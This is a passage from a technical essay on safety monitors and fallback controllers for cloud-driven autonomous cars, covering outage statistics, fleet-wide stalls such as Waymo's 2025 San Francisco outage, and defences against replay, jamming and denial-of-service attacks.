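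Many fallbacks would be brief. If the fallback controller brakes hard, at 6 m/s², the car stops completely in any outage longer than about 4.6 seconds, and such outages occur 2.4 times an hour. If the road ahead stays clear and the controller brakes at 2 m/s² instead, stopping takes 10 seconds and complete stops fall to 0.6 an hour.

These rates come from assumed outages, and real ones may have a different distribution. If outage lengths were exponentially distributed with an average of 5 seconds, only one outage in 400 would last more than 30 seconds, yet Fezeu and colleagues recorded a 30-second disruption in a drive of about seven and a half minutes. The same 30 lost seconds could be 300 separate misses, which would cause no fallback, or one outage, which would cause a single fallback and a long stop. An operator therefore can't estimate the number of fallbacks from the average or 99th-percentile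 delay. Measuring the length and location of each gap between acceptable commands would be more useful.

If the network met Parsa and colleagues' target of one late reply in 100,000, grouping the late replies together would do little harm, because they would amount to a single 5-second outage in 139 hours. The network on Minneapolis roads is far less reliable than that.

### Returning control to the cloud policy

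Returning control to the cloud policy needs no new safety proof, because the monitor applies the same test whichever controller is driving. The vehicle can therefore execute the first acceptable command after an outage immediately, though it might still wait in case the connection fails again.

Where coverage is weak, commands might arrive for one second and then stop for two. If commands expire after 1.2 seconds, the fallback controller would brake 20 times a minute, and the policy would speed up again in between. The car would be safe in the theorem's sense, but its passengers would feel ill and the drivers behind would have trouble predicting it. This alternation stops if the monitor waits for 5 seconds of uninterrupted, acceptable commands before it returns control to the policy.

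If the fallback controller can only brake, a 5-second wait turns every fallback into a complete stop, because a car at 20 m/s stops after 3.3 seconds of hard braking. In the example with six outages an hour, that means 4.7 stops instead of 2.4. Without the wait, a 1.5-second outage would have slowed the car by only 1.2 m/s. To avoid the extra stops, the fallback controller can hold a moderate speed during the wait, if it can stay in its lane and detect obstacles. Alternatively, the policy can resume control immediately under a temporary speed limit, which lengthens the expiry time in case the connection drops again.

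In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) tested a more elaborate rule in the CARLA driving simulator. The switch to the safety controller uses a quick estimate of each controller's speed and risk of collision. The switch back can use a slower search, because the safety controller is driving meanwhile. This search simulates possible changes in the weather, traffic and sensors over the next three stretches of road, and it penalizes every earlier switch. The penalty applies only to the return, since delaying the switch to the safety controller could cause a crash. The rule also bars the return at intersections, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

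They drove each of four tracks 30 times. On the third track, the median travel time was 291 seconds with the learned controller alone, 565 with a permanent switch to the safety controller, 427 with a return rule that looked only one step ahead, and 362 with a planned return. Planning also led to fewer returns on average than the one-step rule, 3.0 instead of 4.7 on that track and 2.4 instead of 4.5 on the first. The planned return was also faster than the permanent switch on the first and fourth tracks.

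These results support looking ahead before returning control, but they don't establish safety. The study used the simulator's autopilot as its safety controller, and the autopilot failed to finish the second track in all 30 runs, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise. Luo and colleagues say the switch into safety mode would need separate verification in a real system. They simulated bad weather and blocked cameras. For a cloud-driven car, the corresponding forecast would be a map of where earlier cars lost their connections. If the map shows a tunnel 200 metres ahead, returning control now would lead to another fallback in 10 seconds.

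### When many cars stop together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

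Waymo's cars drive themselves and request remote help only in some situations. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may request confirmation first. In one day, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The cars sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves.

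This account attributes the delays to a queue for remote help. It doesn't report a loss of connection, and at least some of the cars must have been reachable, since Waymo could direct its fleet to park. The mobile network may still have contributed. When centro.co.il published *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025), Waymo had not answered the reporter's question about whether slow mobile data had played a role.

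Robotaxis also stall for reasons other than network delay. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that crews had to tow several with empty batteries. Counting every stationary robotaxi as a network failure would therefore overstate the problem, but counting only lost connections would miss the December backlog. A queue at the server has the same effect on a waiting car as a slow radio link, but the remedy is different, because an overloaded help desk needs more staff or fewer requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

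An outage that hits a whole fleet also weakens a safety argument made for one car. In the earlier example, the fallback controller drives for about 24 seconds an hour. If 1,000 cars had their outages at unrelated times, an average of between six and seven would be in fallback at any moment, and seldom more than 15. If all the outages coincided, each car would still spend the same average time in fallback, but all 1,000 would brake at once.

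Each car's monitor may have confirmed that the car can reach a place to stop, but if 30 cars are relying on the same 20 parking bays, ten of them will be left without one. Their safety proofs depend on a free bay staying free, and that assumption fails when other cars' fallback controllers take the bays. The assumption that traffic will flow around a stopped car can fail in the same way, since it may hold for one car but not when a second stops beside it. Fleet operators can reserve places for individual cars while the connection still works, or limit how many cars enter an area with few places to stop. The reservations have to be stored in the cars, because the cars need them most when they can't reach the server.

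Stopped cars can also make the outage worse. In the New York model, the average wait for the uplink is proportional to

ρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the cell's capacity in use. The wait is nine times as long at 90 percent load as at 50 percent, and 99 times as long at 99 percent. Parsa and colleagues note that the busiest cells may carry three to five times the average load, which their study doesn't model. With an average of ten cars per cell, that would be 30 to 50 cars, while a 5G-Advanced cell can serve only about 27 that upload features. Late replies make some cars brake, the traffic behind them slows down, and more cars collect in the overloaded cell. A stationary car can help by reducing its uploads, as long as it sends enough for the policy to resume.

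Servers can also be overloaded. Parsa and colleagues calculate that, to keep queues short, a typical site needs 15 to 25 percent more processors than its average load requires. That margin is too small if one of two equal sites fails and its cars switch to the other, because the remaining site's load doubles. When the first site recovers, every waiting car may request a command at once. A staggered return, like Waymo's return of cars to depots in waves, would prevent a second overload. The wait before control returns can vary randomly from car to car to stagger the requests.

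Easy updates are an attraction of a cloud policy, but they create another shared cause of fallback. If an operator installs a faulty model on the servers, every car may receive commands that its monitor rejects. Each monitor protects its own car, but the whole fleet falls back. The operator can limit this by giving the new model to a few cars first and keeping the old one ready.

According to the Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), the engineers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want operators above a certain fleet size to meet additional permit requirements, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman said that an earthquake would have been a problem. An earthquake could cut power, damage the mobile network, block roads and send ambulances out at the same time, so a permit test that tried only one of these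 failures would miss the hardest case.

### An attacker on the network

The switching theorem covers every possible command, so the monitor tests forged commands, and old commands that an attacker records and resends, just as it tests the cloud policy's own. This protection holds as long as the attacker can't alter the monitor, the fallback controller, the onboard sensors or the connection to the brakes. It doesn't extend to attacks that deceive the car's lidar, because the theorem also assumes reliable sensor readings.

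The monitor accepts any command that leaves the car recoverable, though, and a series of such commands can still take passengers to the wrong place. Authentication prevents outsiders from misdirecting the car this way. The server attaches to each message a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the car discards any message whose code doesn't match.

A recorded message still carries a valid authentication code when it is replayed, so the car also needs to check that each message is new. It can use the frame number that the server returns, if the code covers that number and the car accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used. If frame numbers start again from zero after a restart, old recordings could match them, so the car should also choose a new random value each time it starts and require the server to include it in its messages.

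Neither check helps if the attacker controls the server, because the server holds the key. Ali and colleagues point out that cloud control requires trust in cloud providers, software supply chains, stored models and access credentials. If the server is compromised, the monitor keeps the car from entering an inadmissible state, but the operator needs other checks on routes and destinations.

Cryptography also can't guarantee that a message arrives. An attacker who jams the radio link, or holds messages back until they are too old, can trigger the fallback controller at a chosen time and place. The theorem still holds in this case because it allows any pattern of missing commands, but estimates that assume random outages no longer apply. If stopping would be dangerous during 1 percent of the driving time, 4.7 random fallbacks an hour would put one in such a place about every 21 hours, while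 an attacker could cause one on every trip. A designer therefore can't accept a dangerous stopping place because outages there are rare.

A second network operator or another type of link makes jamming harder, and a longer expiry time lets the car keep driving through short interference. A determined attacker can still stop the journey. An attacker who causes interference across a whole district can stop many cars at once, with the consequences described for accidental outages.

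Two designs have tested Simplex against attacks on the computer that runs the unverified controller. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) was a response to Stuxnet, malware that had infected industrial controllers and driven motors outside their normal range while making everything look normal to operators. It extended System-Level Simplex, which runs the monitor and the fallback controller on separate, trusted hardware. In *S3A*, this hardware checked the physical state and also measured how long the unverified controller took to run, because added code changes the timing. On an inverted pendulum, the prototype could detect timing deviations as small as 0.6 microseconds. Even if an attacker gained full administrative rights on the main computer and avoided detection, the trusted hardware would keep the plant safe.

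Only part of this design carries over to a cloud policy. The timing check relies on a controller that takes nearly the same time in every cycle, whereas response times from a shared server over a mobile network vary by far more than a microsecond. Mohan and colleagues also assume that trusted engineers make the rare updates in person, and driving policies are hosted in the cloud partly to avoid in-person updates. The separation of hardware and the check on the physical state don't depend on either assumption.

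Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tried to overwhelm a real drone's computer in flight. The unverified controller ran in a *container*, a restricted software environment, and sent motor commands 400 times a second to a monitor outside the container. The monitor switched to the safety controller if the gap between two commands was too long or if the drone's tilt or heading was too far from its target.

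When the attacker shut down the unverified controller, the first rule detected the silence and the drone recovered. Flooding the motor-command port with messages didn't produce a clear silence, and the drone began to fly in widening circles until the second rule triggered the switch and the safety controller steadied it. A timeout alone would probably not have been enough in that test, and it may not be enough for a car whose modem is busy with useless messages.

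The third attack used up the memory bandwidth that the container shared with the safety controller, without altering any commands. The drone crashed when the container's memory use was unlimited, but with a limit it wobbled and then stabilised. The flights demonstrate the mechanism but don't prove that it always works, because they took place indoors with an external positioning system and the host computer ran ordinary Linux with real-time modifications. In a car, an equivalent limit has to protect the monitor and the fallback controller from everything that handles network traffic, because the theorem's timing premise fails if an attacker can slow them down.
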